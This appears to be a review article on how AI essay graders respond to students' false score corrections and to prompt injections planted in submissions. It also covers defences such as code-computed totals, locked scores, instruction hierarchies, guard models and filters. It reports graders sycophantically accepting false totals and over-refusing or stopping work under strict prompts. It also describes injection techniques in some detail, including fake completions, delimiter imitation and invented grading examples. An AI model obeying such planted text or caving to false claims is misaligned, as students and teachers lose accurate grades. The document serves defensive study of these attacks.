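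The last column is harder to reconcile with other research. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) assumes that sycophancy affects only the answer, on the grounds that a model's reasoning often argues for one conclusion before the last line, in JSON, gives the opposite. Islam and colleagues almost never saw this. Tang and colleagues' conversations seem to fall in between, because the reasoning often still contained the correct fact when the reply endorsed the false one. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. For instance, DeepSeek's reasoning about traffic lights contained both the truth and a plan to agree with the user instead, so one judge could call it sound and another could call it sycophantic.

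An auditor can catch a false total by comparing a grader's reasoning with its score, but only if the grader hasn't changed its reasoning. Kim and Khashabi's logs suggest that models often do change it, although the researchers didn't count how many times this happened.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the altered reasoning causes the wrong answer. They used questions on which a model had given way to all five kinds of pressure they tried, from a flat assertion to claims of authority. They replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, left the user's claim in place, and let the model write only the final answer. On the mathematics problems, 79.2% of the wrong answers became right again. Gemini and Grok corrected almost all of theirs, and GPT-5.4 Mini corrected about half. On the pathology questions, where the model mostly has to judge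 what a slide shows, only 31.4% became right again.

A disputed total is much more like the mathematics problems, because the answer follows from steps the model can write down. The grader would probably repeat the 6 if its original addition appeared directly before its new total. A disputed score for depth of analysis is closer to the pathology questions, and restoring the original comment might help much less. The results without this repair also support this distinction. When the challenge came after the model's answer instead of with the question, the models gave in to it in their reasoning less often on mathematics but more often on pathology.

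Flatly asserting a different answer was the most effective kind of pressure on average, as it was in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. It was also the hardest to undo, with recovery 24.6 percentage points lower than after the other kinds of pressure once the correct reasoning was restored. A student who states a total, with no argument for the grader to examine, may therefore have the best chance of success even when the model has the correct working.

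### Whether longer reasoning helps

Models that reason at length before replying are better at finding their own errors. In Tsui's tests they had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, where they corrected errors in their own replies more often than the same errors from a user. He attributes this to training on examples in which a model makes a mistake, notices it and backtracks. Training an ordinary model on about 5,300 such examples shrank its blind spot by 76%, although nearly all the examples came from outside mathematics.

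More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at resisting false corrections. Islam and colleagues compared the length of each model's reasoning with whether it adopted the user's wrong answer, and found only weak correlations, positive for some models and kinds of pressure and negative for others. Since they didn't vary the length themselves, harder questions may have led to both longer reasoning and more concessions. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* reports a test that did vary GPT-5's reasoning effort, and it showed no simple benefit either.

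Longer reasoning gives a model as much room to justify the claim as to check it. With five criterion scores, the grader can check the claim in one line by copying its original scores and adding them. That settles the sum, and any further reasoning can only reconsider the individual scores, which the student never disputed.

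## When the claim is written into the submitted work

A false correction works differently when it is part of the submitted essay. A one-shot grader reads the essay before it awards any points, so a claim that the points add up to 8, not 6, refers to a sum the grader hasn't calculated yet.

### Correcting a score that doesn't exist

The student therefore has to invent the score as well as the mistake. Security researchers call this kind of prompt injection fake completion. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes it for software that combines a developer's instruction and outside data in a single prompt. The attacker extends the data with a made-up response to that instruction, then adds an instruction of their own. A model that accepts the response as genuine treats its first task as finished and starts on the attacker's. The made-up response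 can be as crude as a generic line saying the task is complete, which the paper used in its experiments.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked to summarise a job candidate's CV. The candidate has added a plausible summary to the CV, as though the model had already written it, followed by a request for a glowing verdict. In a longer version, the attacker also invents further exchanges between a user and the model. A false correction in an essay would resemble the longer version, because it needs an invented score, an invented objection and a request for a new total. Neither version involves a disputed score.

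The student also knows less than in a chat, where they can see the 6 and ask for a slightly higher number. Li and colleagues assume that students in an exam know neither the rubric nor the grading prompt, so they would have to guess the scale. An invented total of 8 might help on a 10-point scale but could lower the score on a 27-point one.

Much of the evidence about pushback applies only loosely here, because the grader has no earlier answer to give up. Yao and colleagues found in tests that models with further training were much less likely to adopt a user's answer when it came before the question than when it came after the model's own answer. Those answers were in the user's own message, and a grader should give even less weight to a claim in an essay.

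An invented score might influence a grader even if the grader doesn't mistake it for a real one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that scored answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an earlier attempt's score. The answer to each task stayed the same when the stated score changed, so the score was not evidence of the answer's quality. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the independence of an evaluation. But the prompt gave the earlier score as background information, outside the answer. Every earlier score was also below the pass mark of 4, so the experiment doesn't cover a student who invents a nearly perfect one.

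### Mistaking the essay for a message

The instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's text above the user's and both above outside material, so the rubric outranks every sentence in the essay. A planted correction can work as an instruction only if the model fails to apply this ranking and treats the student's sentence as coming from someone entitled to correct the score, such as the teacher.

Ye and colleagues measured this kind of confusion with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the classifiers on identical web text inside different tags, so only the tags differed. When text sounded like a user's message but had the tag for outside material, the classifiers for three of the models still gave a 79–88% probability that it came from a user.

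This confusion also predicted what the models did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In another test, planted text that imitated the reasoning a model writes before it replies worked in 61% of attempts, but only 10% worked when the same arguments were rephrased in a different style. None of these tests involved grades, but a planted passage that reads like the grader's own arithmetic might cause the same confusion.

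A model can also notice something odd in a document and still act on it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and asking for a worked answer sheet. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth question that only software could read. Both assistants remarked that this question wasn't on the printed page, and both solved it. Neither complied with another hidden request, a stranger one for a cryptographic signature.

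Howard recorded only one run per assistant for each version, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens. It does suggest why a model that ignores obvious orders might still accept a false correction. The extra question looked like part of the quiz, and an invented record of points could similarly look like part of the grading paperwork.

### What students tried in Taiwan

In the 2024 course at National Taiwan University, Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade six assignments for 1,028 students. Of the 838 students who agreed to share their answers to an end-of-semester survey, 53% said they had never tried to manipulate the grader, which leaves 47% who had.

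That share is probably higher than it would be in most courses. The course was about generative AI, and the teachers didn't ban manipulation. Among engineering and computer science students, 51% tried it, compared with 27% of those in liberal arts. Students could also run the grader themselves, about 80 times per assignment, and hand in whichever result they preferred.

This made even unreliable tricks worthwhile. One student invented a rule that any essay containing a certain word deserved a 10, and submitted little else. When Chiang and colleagues graded this submission 20 times, the average was 3.6, and the spread suggests most scores were close to 0 or 10. If each try had a 36% chance of a 10, a student who tried ten times would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one 10, compared with 36% for a student in an ordinary exam, who gets only one try.

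Chiang and colleagues published no attempts in which the student claims that an earlier total was wrong, but two of the published attempts change how the grader computes the final score. In one, the student added solved equations and asked for the higher of two scores, one for the essay and one for the mathematics. The mathematics was correct, and this was the attempt that received 10 out of 10 in all 20 runs.

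The other attempt came after the teachers had strengthened their prompt by marking where the student's text began and ended and telling the grader to ignore any rule changes inside it. The student imitated the closing marker, then added a rule that gave 100 points for submitting any summary at all and asked the grader to add those points to the ones from the real criteria. The grader gave full marks to a summary consisting of one irrelevant sentence.

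This is the closest published case to a false correction inside a submission. The student gave the grader extra points to add, much like a student in a chat who supplies a false list of criterion scores, so the grader could add correctly and still report an undeserved total. But the student changed the rules openly and didn't claim that the grader had made a mistake. Chiang and colleagues think such attempts work because the grader can't tell where the submission starts and ends, so it treats the student's rules as part of the teacher's.

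Some scores were wrong because of the software that extracted them. One student submitted only a request for a 10 and received an average score of 8.5. According to Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 always identified this submission as undeserving of a high score, but its reply sometimes repeated the student's request, and the software extracted the 10 from it. Another submission received a 94 every time, although the maximum was 10. Software that moves impossible scores to the nearest limit, as SaaSBench's does, would have turned that 94 into full marks.

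### Thirty questions and five graders

Li and colleagues tested one-shot graders under stricter conditions, in which the student doesn't know the questions in advance, so the same planted text has to work on all of them. The researchers used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Five models graded the answers with and without the planted text.

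The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of manipulated answers that scored higher than the same answers without the manipulation. It averaged 56.9% across all graders, sets of questions and types of planted text. The table shows the results for short instructions the researchers wrote by hand. Each range covers the four sets of questions.

| Grader | Answers that scored higher | Average change, as a share of the scale |
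|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | +40% to +83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84–91% | +20% to +76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64–99% | +12% to +43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39–92% | +11% to +34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5–9% | −7% to +2% |

Llama raised every score, but Claude rarely raised any. On one set of questions, Claude lowered scores by an average of 6.5% of the scale, so a student who wrote the claim into their work could have lost points.

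The researchers wrote five of these instructions. One is an order to award full marks, and another is a request to play a lenient teacher. The other three are announcements that the rubric, the reference answer or the question has changed. Like a false correction, they misstate a fact about the grading. The one about the question even includes a sum, because it replaces the exam question with a trivial addition that the student has answered correctly. But none of the five is about how the points add up, and the published rates combine all of them.

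In a second approach, another language model wrote the planted text and revised it after seeing the scores it produced on practice questions. This worked less consistently than the hand-written instructions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited feedback, since the model could see from the score that an attempt had failed but not why. A student who sees only a grade would have the same difficulty refining a false correction.

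The most effective text consisted of 32 invented examples of grading, in which poor or even blank answers received full marks along with a justification. It contained no orders to the grader, yet on one set of questions it raised as many as 72% of Claude's scores. Like a false correction, these examples present the grader with scores that nobody awarded, but they concern other students' answers and don't say that anyone made a mistake. A teacher who opened the submission would also be much more likely to notice 32 examples than a single sentence about the total.

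Li and colleagues measured attention in one grader, Qwen3-4B. Attention indicates how much a model draws on each part of the text as it writes. When they planted a hand-written instruction, it received more attention than the rubric, and attention to the rubric fell more than attention to other parts of the prompt. The planted text may therefore weaken the rubric's influence as well as add a competing instruction. All these results come from graders without special protection, and the defences the researchers tried reduced the attacks' success rates.

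### Leading models and simple orders

In their study of hidden orders, Wanjura and colleagues found much smaller effects on larger models. They graded 72 student papers and 72 research papers ten times each under every condition, for a total of about 40,000 gradings. Scores from the leading models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point on the 10-point rubric. Scores from GPT-4o mini rose by almost 2 points on the same rubric.

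Gemini 3 Pro was an exception to the low average for the leading models. It raised the scores it gave by more than 10 percentage points when the long version of the order was at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. The order had no effect when it was at the end.

The models hardly ever mentioned the hidden orders, even when they didn't follow them. The leading models mentioned them in only 1.4% of gradings, and GPT-4o mini never did. The short order drew a comment more often than the long one (2.3% compared with 0.6%), possibly because the long one ended with a request not to mention it. So a teacher can't assume that an essay contains no planted text just because the grader doesn't mention any.

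The Estonian study, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested one instruction on GPT-4.1 using 100 essays by ninth-grade students. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points, or 24% of the 27-point scale, and one essay gained 16 points. GPT-4.1 gave the whole year group an average of almost 18 points, so a typical essay could gain only about 9. The researchers describe the test as a small investigation rather than a systematic analysis.

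GPT-4.1 graded each of the nine criteria in a separate call, so it couldn't raise one score because it had already raised another. The instruction in the submission raised the criterion scores themselves, and the inflated total was their correct sum. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-Chat reviewing scientific papers. One planted instruction raised all three rubric scores to the maximum and shortened the section on the paper's weaknesses by about 88%.

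Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal a problem in either case. After a dispute in a chat, an auditor can compare the new scores with the earlier ones, but here there are no earlier scores unless someone also grades a copy of the work without the planted text.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains much of the gap between 56.9% and 2.6 percentage points, although the two figures also measure different things. Wanjura and colleagues mostly tested the leading models of the time. Four of the five graders in the study by Li and colleagues were small or inexpensive models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The results for Claude were largely similar, since neither study found that short orders had much effect.

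Larger models also did better in some tests of AI reviewers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found clear effects on most models, but little or no effect on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In Li and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter version raised every score. The two tests used different tasks, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Size is also not enough to protect a grader, since GPT-4.1, OpenAI's larger model in that series, raised the score of every essay in the Estonian test.

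The kind of planted text also matters. Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple orders and warn that more sophisticated text could have larger effects. The invented grading examples support that warning, since they worked on Claude when short orders didn't. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, found that wording affected Gemini 3 Flash more than any other factor tested. The most effective wording almost determined the outcome, while repeating an instruction didn't reliably help. A model's resistance to orders is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a false correction.

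Where inserted text has the most effect varies between models. Gemini 3 Flash reacted most to instructions at the bottom of a paper, but instructions there had no effect on the larger Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o mini also reacted most to text at the end. A student who doesn't know which model grades the work can't know where a planted claim would work best.

The teacher's prompt can also change the results, and the one in the Estonian test had no protection against planted instructions. Even when the student plants nothing, a few sentences in the prompt can matter a great deal, as Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) show in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*. They had AI graders mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best setup had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, smaller than the average difference between two human graders. But when they added a short introduction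 telling the grader to be strict, 14 of 17 open models had average errors of at least 8 points, and three of them stopped grading.

Two sentences about withholding credit caused the damage. One of them, a ban on partial credit, was enough by itself to make two of three models stop grading. The sentences came from the people who ran the grader, so the models were right to treat them as instructions. Still, the result shows that a grader can be accurate with one prompt and fail with a slightly different one, so the results of a planted-text test apply most directly to the prompt it used.

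No published test of planted text against AI graders appears to cover models released since the middle of 2026. Howard's quiz is more recent, but it had the assistants solve problems, not grade them. The low figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 suggest that newer leading models also resist simple orders, but they are weaker evidence about the cheaper models a school might choose for thousands of essays.

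### When any rise counts

The attack success rate treats a small rise in a score the same as a large one. In the Estonian test, it would be 100% because every essay gained points, but the average gain was only 24% of the scale. Llama 3.1 8B also had a rate of 100%, with gains of up to 83% of the scale. The success rate may matter to a student who needs only one more point to pass, but a student who wants to turn a failing grade into a top one needs a large gain.

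Ordinary variation between gradings can also inflate the rate. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT gave the same assignment significantly different scores on separate attempts. About 150 students in the Taiwan course complained about such differences, and one compared regrading to "spinning a slot machine".

Suppose a grader gives an answer 2 points out of 3 in 80% of gradings and 3 points in the other 20%. If researchers grade the answer once without planted text and once with planted text that has no effect, the second score will be higher in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), and they would count each of these as a success. If they instead compare the average of five gradings with the text to the average of five without it, the text will appear to succeed about 34% of the time. Averages are more precise, but they are also less likely to be exactly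 equal, so more comparisons show a small rise.

On one set of questions in Li and colleagues' study, text that another model had written and revised raised 28.8% of GPT-5 mini's scores. The average gain was 3.0% of the scale, which could be due to chance (p = 0.096). The text may therefore have had no effect, although the success rate alone might suggest that it could help more than a quarter of students.

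The average change doesn't have this problem, because chance rises and falls tend to cancel out. But a few very large gains can produce a high average even if most scores stay the same, so Li and colleagues report both figures. Chance can't explain their strongest results, such as the 84–91% success rate on Gemini 3 Flash, where scores rose by at least 20% of the scale on average. To tell whether chance explains the weaker results, researchers would need to regrade the unchanged answers and count how many scores rise without any planted text.

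## Grading systems that keep a false claim from changing the score

The surest way to protect a sum from a false claim is to have software calculate it instead of the model. Developers can also lock the score record once grading ends and control who decides complaints. These measures are part of the software around the model, so they can work even when the model is easy to persuade. The evidence is more mixed for training, warnings and filters, which are meant to make the model itself harder to mislead.

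### Letting code add the points

If ordinary code adds the criterion scores, a false claim about the sum can't change the total. In the essay example, the stored scores are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the code records 6 even if the model apologises and writes 8 in the chat. The code must take the scores from the grader's original result, or it may add up false scores that the model copied from the student.

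Some developers also keep the model from assigning points. In the quiz grader described on mpt.solutions, a developer's blog, the model decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, and code calculates the score. Someone who manipulates the model can change its decision on a criterion but can't set the total directly. Anand did something similar in his data science course, where he split a one-mark criterion for well-structured code into five yes/no checks, such as whether the program handles errors. He told the model to explain its reasoning before each answer and to choose "no" if unsure. He had not measured how much this improved consistency.

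In the essay example, each criterion worth 2 points could become two yes/no questions worth 1 point each. To raise the score from 6 to 8, the student would have to get the grader to change two specific answers from "no" to "yes", and a teacher could check each one against the essay.

But code can't protect the grading decisions. In the mpt.solutions tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, marked an answer fully correct even though it repeated the rubric's wording without answering the question. Grading each criterion in a separate call may keep one successful claim from influencing the other scores, but it didn't help in the Estonian test, where every call included the planted instruction.

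### Locking the recorded score

Locking the criterion scores and total when grading ends prevents later chat messages from changing them. If a student persuades the model to write 8, the gradebook still has 6. The lock also prevents software from recording an 8 because it was the last number in a reply that correctly rejected it, and it preserves the original scores that an auditor would need.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a typed exam that separates conversation from grading. An interviewer agent talks to the student, while a hidden evaluator scores the answers against the rubric and tells the interviewer what to ask next. The interviewer doesn't have the rubric or the reference answers. The system saves the evaluator's assessment after every turn. An instructor can override a grade afterwards, and the system logs who did so.

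A student can still try to influence the evaluator, because it reads the whole conversation. Challen and Zilles tested the system with simulated students, including one that inserted fake system tags and another that used psychological manipulation. Both received the lowest grade, which was correct because they knew nothing about the topic. None of the adversarial students had earned a middling grade and wanted a slightly higher one, so the test didn't cover cases like raising a score from 6 to 8.

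A system that locks scores also needs a way to correct real mistakes. Code can handle addition errors by comparing the stored total with the sum of the stored criterion scores, without relying on the model or the student's claim. Students should still see their criterion scores so they can check the sum themselves.

Students may not need to see all of the grader's output. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* recommends giving instructors a detailed view for disputes, with evidence for each score, the model's confidence and possible alternative scores. Students would get a shorter view without the grader's deliberations, so they couldn't quote an alternative score of 8 as though the grader had awarded it.

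### Appeals and fresh regrades

An appeal form can require the student to name a criterion and cite the part of the work that deserves more points. A claim that the total should be 8 doesn't meet this requirement, so code checks the addition and the appeal goes no further. If the student writes that the third paragraph earns another point for depth of analysis, a grader can read that paragraph and decide whether the student is right.

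The next choice is who decides the appeal. In the Turkish programming course, the model that reviewed appeals received the student's objection and the first evaluation. Aytutuldu and colleagues report that appealed quiz grades rose by an average of 14.8 points out of 100, compared with 5.7 for the midterm and 7.5 for the final. They suggest that quiz grades rose most because quizzes usually had only one question, so one grading mistake affected the whole score. The model could also have produced this pattern by deferring to students, since one concession would change the whole quiz score.

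In a fresh-context regrade, the grader receives the essay and rubric in a new session, without the student's objection or the first score. Regrading the Turkish appeals this way would have helped separate the two explanations. The new scores would be a better comparison than the original grades, because students appealed unusually low scores, which tend to rise on a second grading even if nobody argues for it.

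In the essay example, a fresh grader isn't told that the student wants an 8, but it may still give a different score because gradings vary. Suppose it gives this essay a 6 in 60% of gradings, a 5 in 20% and a 7 in 20%. If the student keeps the higher of the two scores, a baseless appeal has a 20% chance of raising a 6 to a 7 and no risk of lowering it. If the new score always replaces the old one, the chances of gaining and losing a point are equal. That removes the advantage of a baseless appeal, but the risk may discourage students with real grievances. A school could instead keep the first score unless the two differ by more than a set amount, in which case a person would decide.

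Changing the model can also change the score. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading within the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, which would be 1.3 points here, so a regrade should use the same version as the original grading. If that version is no longer available, the school can measure the shift by regrading a fixed set of essays with the new one. A check with 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in the audit.

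Challen and Zilles's original evaluator graded students turn by turn during the conversation. After the course ended, they had another model, Claude Fable 5, grade the complete transcripts without seeing the original grades. It gave the same grade in only 35% of 40 cases. The original evaluator had awarded the top grade 20 times, and the new grader awarded it twice. When the researchers repeated the regrade with the original model, the grades again matched in only about a third of cases, so most of the difference came from grading complete transcripts instead of grading turn by turn.

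The researchers think the evaluator was lenient because it gave students too much credit for points the interviewer had drawn out of them, not because students persuaded it. The regrade still covered everything the students had written, so it wouldn't have removed a false claim from the conversation. It also couldn't settle which grades were right. The two researchers independently graded ten of the transcripts and agreed exactly on six. They now plan to use the whole-transcript grade as the official one and send disagreements to the instructor.

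Regrading with a new grader doesn't help when the false claim is in the essay, because the new grader reads it too. Someone has to remove the claim before the regrade or grade the essay by hand.

A person reviewing an appeal can easily check a sum, but people disagree about criteria. Aytutuldu and colleagues had two people grade the same exam question on 30 papers, and one gave an average of 6.8 points while the other gave 9.0. A student who appeals to a different person may gain points just because that person is more generous, so the reviewer should have to say what the first grader got wrong.

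### Ranking instructions

Some graders have to talk with students, so developers also try to make the model more resistant to false claims. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above outside material.

A model trained this way should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore or refuse it if it doesn't. To teach the first part, Wallace and colleagues split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to carry out the whole request. To teach the second, they added conflicting instructions and trained the model to reply as though it had never seen them. GPT-3.5 Turbo became much more resistant to attacks, including kinds not in its training, but it sometimes refused or ignored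 harmless requests.

Wallace and colleagues treat tasks such as summarising a text as a special case in which no instruction inside the text is legitimate. In one training example, the model has to find the main verbs in a passage that contains an instruction to become a greeting bot. The right response lists the verbs in that instruction. Grading an essay fits this description, so a grader should ignore any request in the essay to recalculate the score. They advise developers to put the task in the system message and the text in a separate user message. If the rubric and essay share one message, they have the same rank, so the model can't use rank to tell them apart.

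The hierarchy is less helpful in a chat. A request to fix a wrong total fits the developer's instructions, so the model should take it up. But ranking instructions can't determine whether the points really add up to 8, so a grader could follow the hierarchy and still accept the false claim. This is an inference from how the hierarchy works, not an experimental result.

The ranking is now an official part of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it the Chain of Command and says that every instruction has a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company's released models do not yet fully follow the document.

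Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report in *IH-Challenge* that further training at OpenAI raised GPT-5 mini's average score for following the instruction hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. They warn that such training is difficult because a model can learn to refuse too much, which in a grader would mean rejecting real corrections.

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested 32 model configurations and found that they followed the hierarchy in 32.9% to 97.8% of cases. On average, models followed it in 84.6% of conflicts between developer and user, but only 69.6% of conflicts between the user and text returned by a tool. A chat dispute is closer to a developer-user conflict, while a claim in an essay is closer to a conflict with tool text. Each test had only one user message, so the results don't show what happens when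 a user disputes a score the model has already given.

Part of the weakness may come from the training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals. Adding such examples made two open models follow the instruction hierarchy better on tasks they had not been trained on. But a false correction is presented as serving the developer's stated goal of an accurate total, so training on conflicting goals may not teach a model to check the correction.

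### Warnings and guard models

Developers who can't retrain a model can add warnings to its prompt. Li and colleagues tried this with their five graders. One warning marked the student's answer as untrusted text, another listed common tricks to ignore, and a third repeated that only the official rubric counted. A fourth combined all three.

The warnings helped, and they changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%. But with every grader except Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than 30% of manipulated answers still scored higher.

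The researchers also tried guard models, which inspect an answer before the grader sees it. The best was PIGuard, which was built to detect prompt injection. The table shows the share of manipulated answers that still scored higher under each defence. In the table, the short instructions are the five hand-written ones, and the invented examples are the 32 fake gradings.

| Grader | Warning, short instructions | Guard, short instructions | Warning, invented examples | Guard, invented examples |
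|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The guard did better than the warnings for every grader, but the comparison favours the guard because Li and colleagues assumed that every flagged answer would get its original score back. In practice, a person or another program would have to remove the planted text and grade what was left. The 22% for Gemini is also hard to reconcile with the guard's overall detection rate of about 94% for short instructions.

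Guards can flag honest students too. The published figures for short instructions imply that PIGuard flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. If 20 students in a group of 1,000 planted such an instruction, PIGuard would flag about 19 of them and about four honest students. A flag should therefore lead to a review rather than an automatic penalty.

A warning's placement may matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning before the student's answer cut attention to a planted instruction by 54.5%, while the two after it cut attention by about 28% and 32%. Li and colleagues suggest that the early warning works better because the model reads how to treat the answer before it reads the answer, but less attention to the instruction doesn't guarantee a correct score.

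### Filtering the answer before grading

A filter tries to remove planted text and pass the rest of the answer to the grader. In *SteadyEval*, Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to do this. An unmodified copy of Mistral then graded the filtered answers. They used 428 answers from university exams in machine learning and computer networking, and added four kinds of planted text to each.

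On a scale from 1 to 10, the planted text raised scores by an average of 1.23 points without the filter and changed them by an average of −0.05 points with it. The table shows how often each kind of planted text raised a score by at least 2 points.

| Planted text | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of a new grading policy | 53.9% | 27.0% |
| Order hidden in a comment | 44.2% | 31.1% |
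| Direct order to give full marks | 41.5% | 35.9% |
| Request to play a supportive friend | 33.2% | 34.7% |

The near-zero average is misleading because large increases and decreases cancelled out. More than a quarter of the attempts still raised the score by 2 points or more, and the filter did not reduce that share for role-play requests.

The test may also have been too easy. In three of the four kinds, labels around the planted text identified it as a student attack, both in the filter's training and in the test. A real student wouldn't provide such labels. The training examples came from the same exams as the test examples, and Anghel and colleagues recommend further tests on separate questions.

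When the researchers added the filter, the average difference from human scores on unmanipulated networking answers grew from 2.59 to 3.27 points. They think the filter sometimes removed protocol names or other short technical terms that had earned partial credit. On machine learning answers, the difference shrank from 2.81 to 2.25 points. A school would need to test such a filter in each course before using it.

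### What a search for commands can miss

To protect the essay grader, a filter would have to recognise that a polite statement that the points add up to 8 is not part of the essay. Many filters learn from examples of orders to ignore the rubric, announcements of new policies, and requests to play a role. A false correction can contain none of these, only a number presented as fact.

No published test appears to have run false corrections through such a filter, so we can only infer that they would get past one. The closest evidence comes from the invented grading examples, which also contain no instructions. PIGuard caught 94% of answers with short instructions but only 78% of those with invented examples. Another guard, OSS-Guard, fell from 96% to 3%. A single sentence about a total gives a guard much less to detect than 32 fake gradings, although its mention of points might still look out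 of place in a history essay.

Warnings in the prompt have a similar weakness. *Can You Trick the Grader?* added persuasive language, such as flattery, pity and appeals to authority, to wrong solutions to math problems. This raised scores by up to 8% on average, and the effect persisted when the researchers added instructions meant to counter it.

A stricter filter could remove every sentence that mentions points, scores or totals. That would catch the false correction, but it would also damage a statistics answer or an essay about school grades. Computing the total outside the model avoids this trade-off for claims about the total.

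### The cost of refusing corrections

Making a grader harsher can keep manipulation from succeeding as often, but it also lowers honest students' scores. Anand rechecked perfect and near-perfect scores with extra instructions to grade impartially. Most manipulation attempts then failed, but one program with planted comments still got full marks. When he told the model to grade harshly, it gave the same program a zero, which he thought was clearly undeserved. His recheck would also miss a student who asked for an 8, because it applied only to scores near the maximum.

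A grader can become more accurate without becoming harsher. Habibullah and colleagues found that strict instructions badly damaged many graders' performance. They also trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded exam answers. After training, the models agreed with the human graders at least as well as the humans agreed with each other, and strict instructions hardly affected the models. The training dealt with instructions from the people running the grader, so its effect on how models respond to students' claims is unknown.

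A grader that never changed a score would resist every false correction, but it would also never fix its own mistakes. In the Taiwan course, 22% of surveyed students said the grader had not properly followed the criteria. Some of them may have been wrong, but that is too many to justify dismissing every complaint. If the grader gave a 6 to work that earned an 8, refusing to reconsider leaves the student 2 points short, which is as large an error as raising a correct 6 to an 8 because of a false correction.

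### Testing both kinds of failure

A fair test would pair true and false corrections that have identical wording. Researchers could do this by changing only the criterion scores in the grader's first reply.

| Case | Criterion scores in the first reply | Total in the first reply | Student's claim | Right total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False correction | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | It should be 8 | 6 |
| True correction | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 6 | It should be 8 | 8 |
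| Real error, wrong correction | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 6 | It should be 8 | 7 |

The grader can't tell the cases apart from the student's message, so it can succeed consistently only by adding the scores. In the last case, a grader that detects an error and then copies the student's number will fail. Current models rarely make mistakes when adding five small numbers, so the researchers would have to write the faulty replies themselves and insert them into the conversation. They should write the correct replies too, in case models treat inserted replies differently from their own.

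The first two cases give the correction rate, which here means the share of true corrections accepted minus the share of false corrections accepted. The table shows some invented results.

| Grader | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% | 10% | 50 |
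| Trusting | 95% | 45% | 50 |
| Adds the scores | 99% | 1% | 98 |

Researchers should publish both shares as well as the difference, because the cautious and trusting graders have the same correction rate but do different amounts of harm. If 10 of 100 complaints were justified, the cautious grader would fix 6 wrong totals and make 9 correct totals wrong, while the trusting grader would fix 9 or 10 and make about 40 wrong.

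The same method can test disputes about criteria. The student could claim that the grader overlooked an opposing argument in the third paragraph, when only one of two versions of the essay contains that argument. Human graders would have to agree beforehand on how many points the argument deserves. This test matters most for systems in which code adds the points, because they should pass the arithmetic test easily.

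When a false correction appears inside an essay, researchers can't compare it with a true one, because the grader hasn't given a score yet. They would instead grade the essay several times with the claim and several times without it. In every version of the test, they should check the score in the gradebook as well as the one in the model's reply, since a locked score may stay the same even when the model accepts the false correction.

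The test also needs enough cases. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all 12 manipulated answers in the mpt.solutions tests. A grader that fails just over one time in five would still pass all 12 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 cases without a mistake.

Developers should repeat the test whenever they change the prompt or the model. During their course, Challen and Zilles revised the rule for when the evaluator should stop asking questions, which unexpectedly changed the grades of weaker simulated students. They caught the problem in testing, before real students used the new version. In the mpt.solutions tests, removing the warnings made no difference to how Claude Sonnet 5 handled manipulated answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 12 with the warnings and 11 without them. That one failure could be chance, but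 a school that switches to a cheaper model can't assume its old test results still apply.
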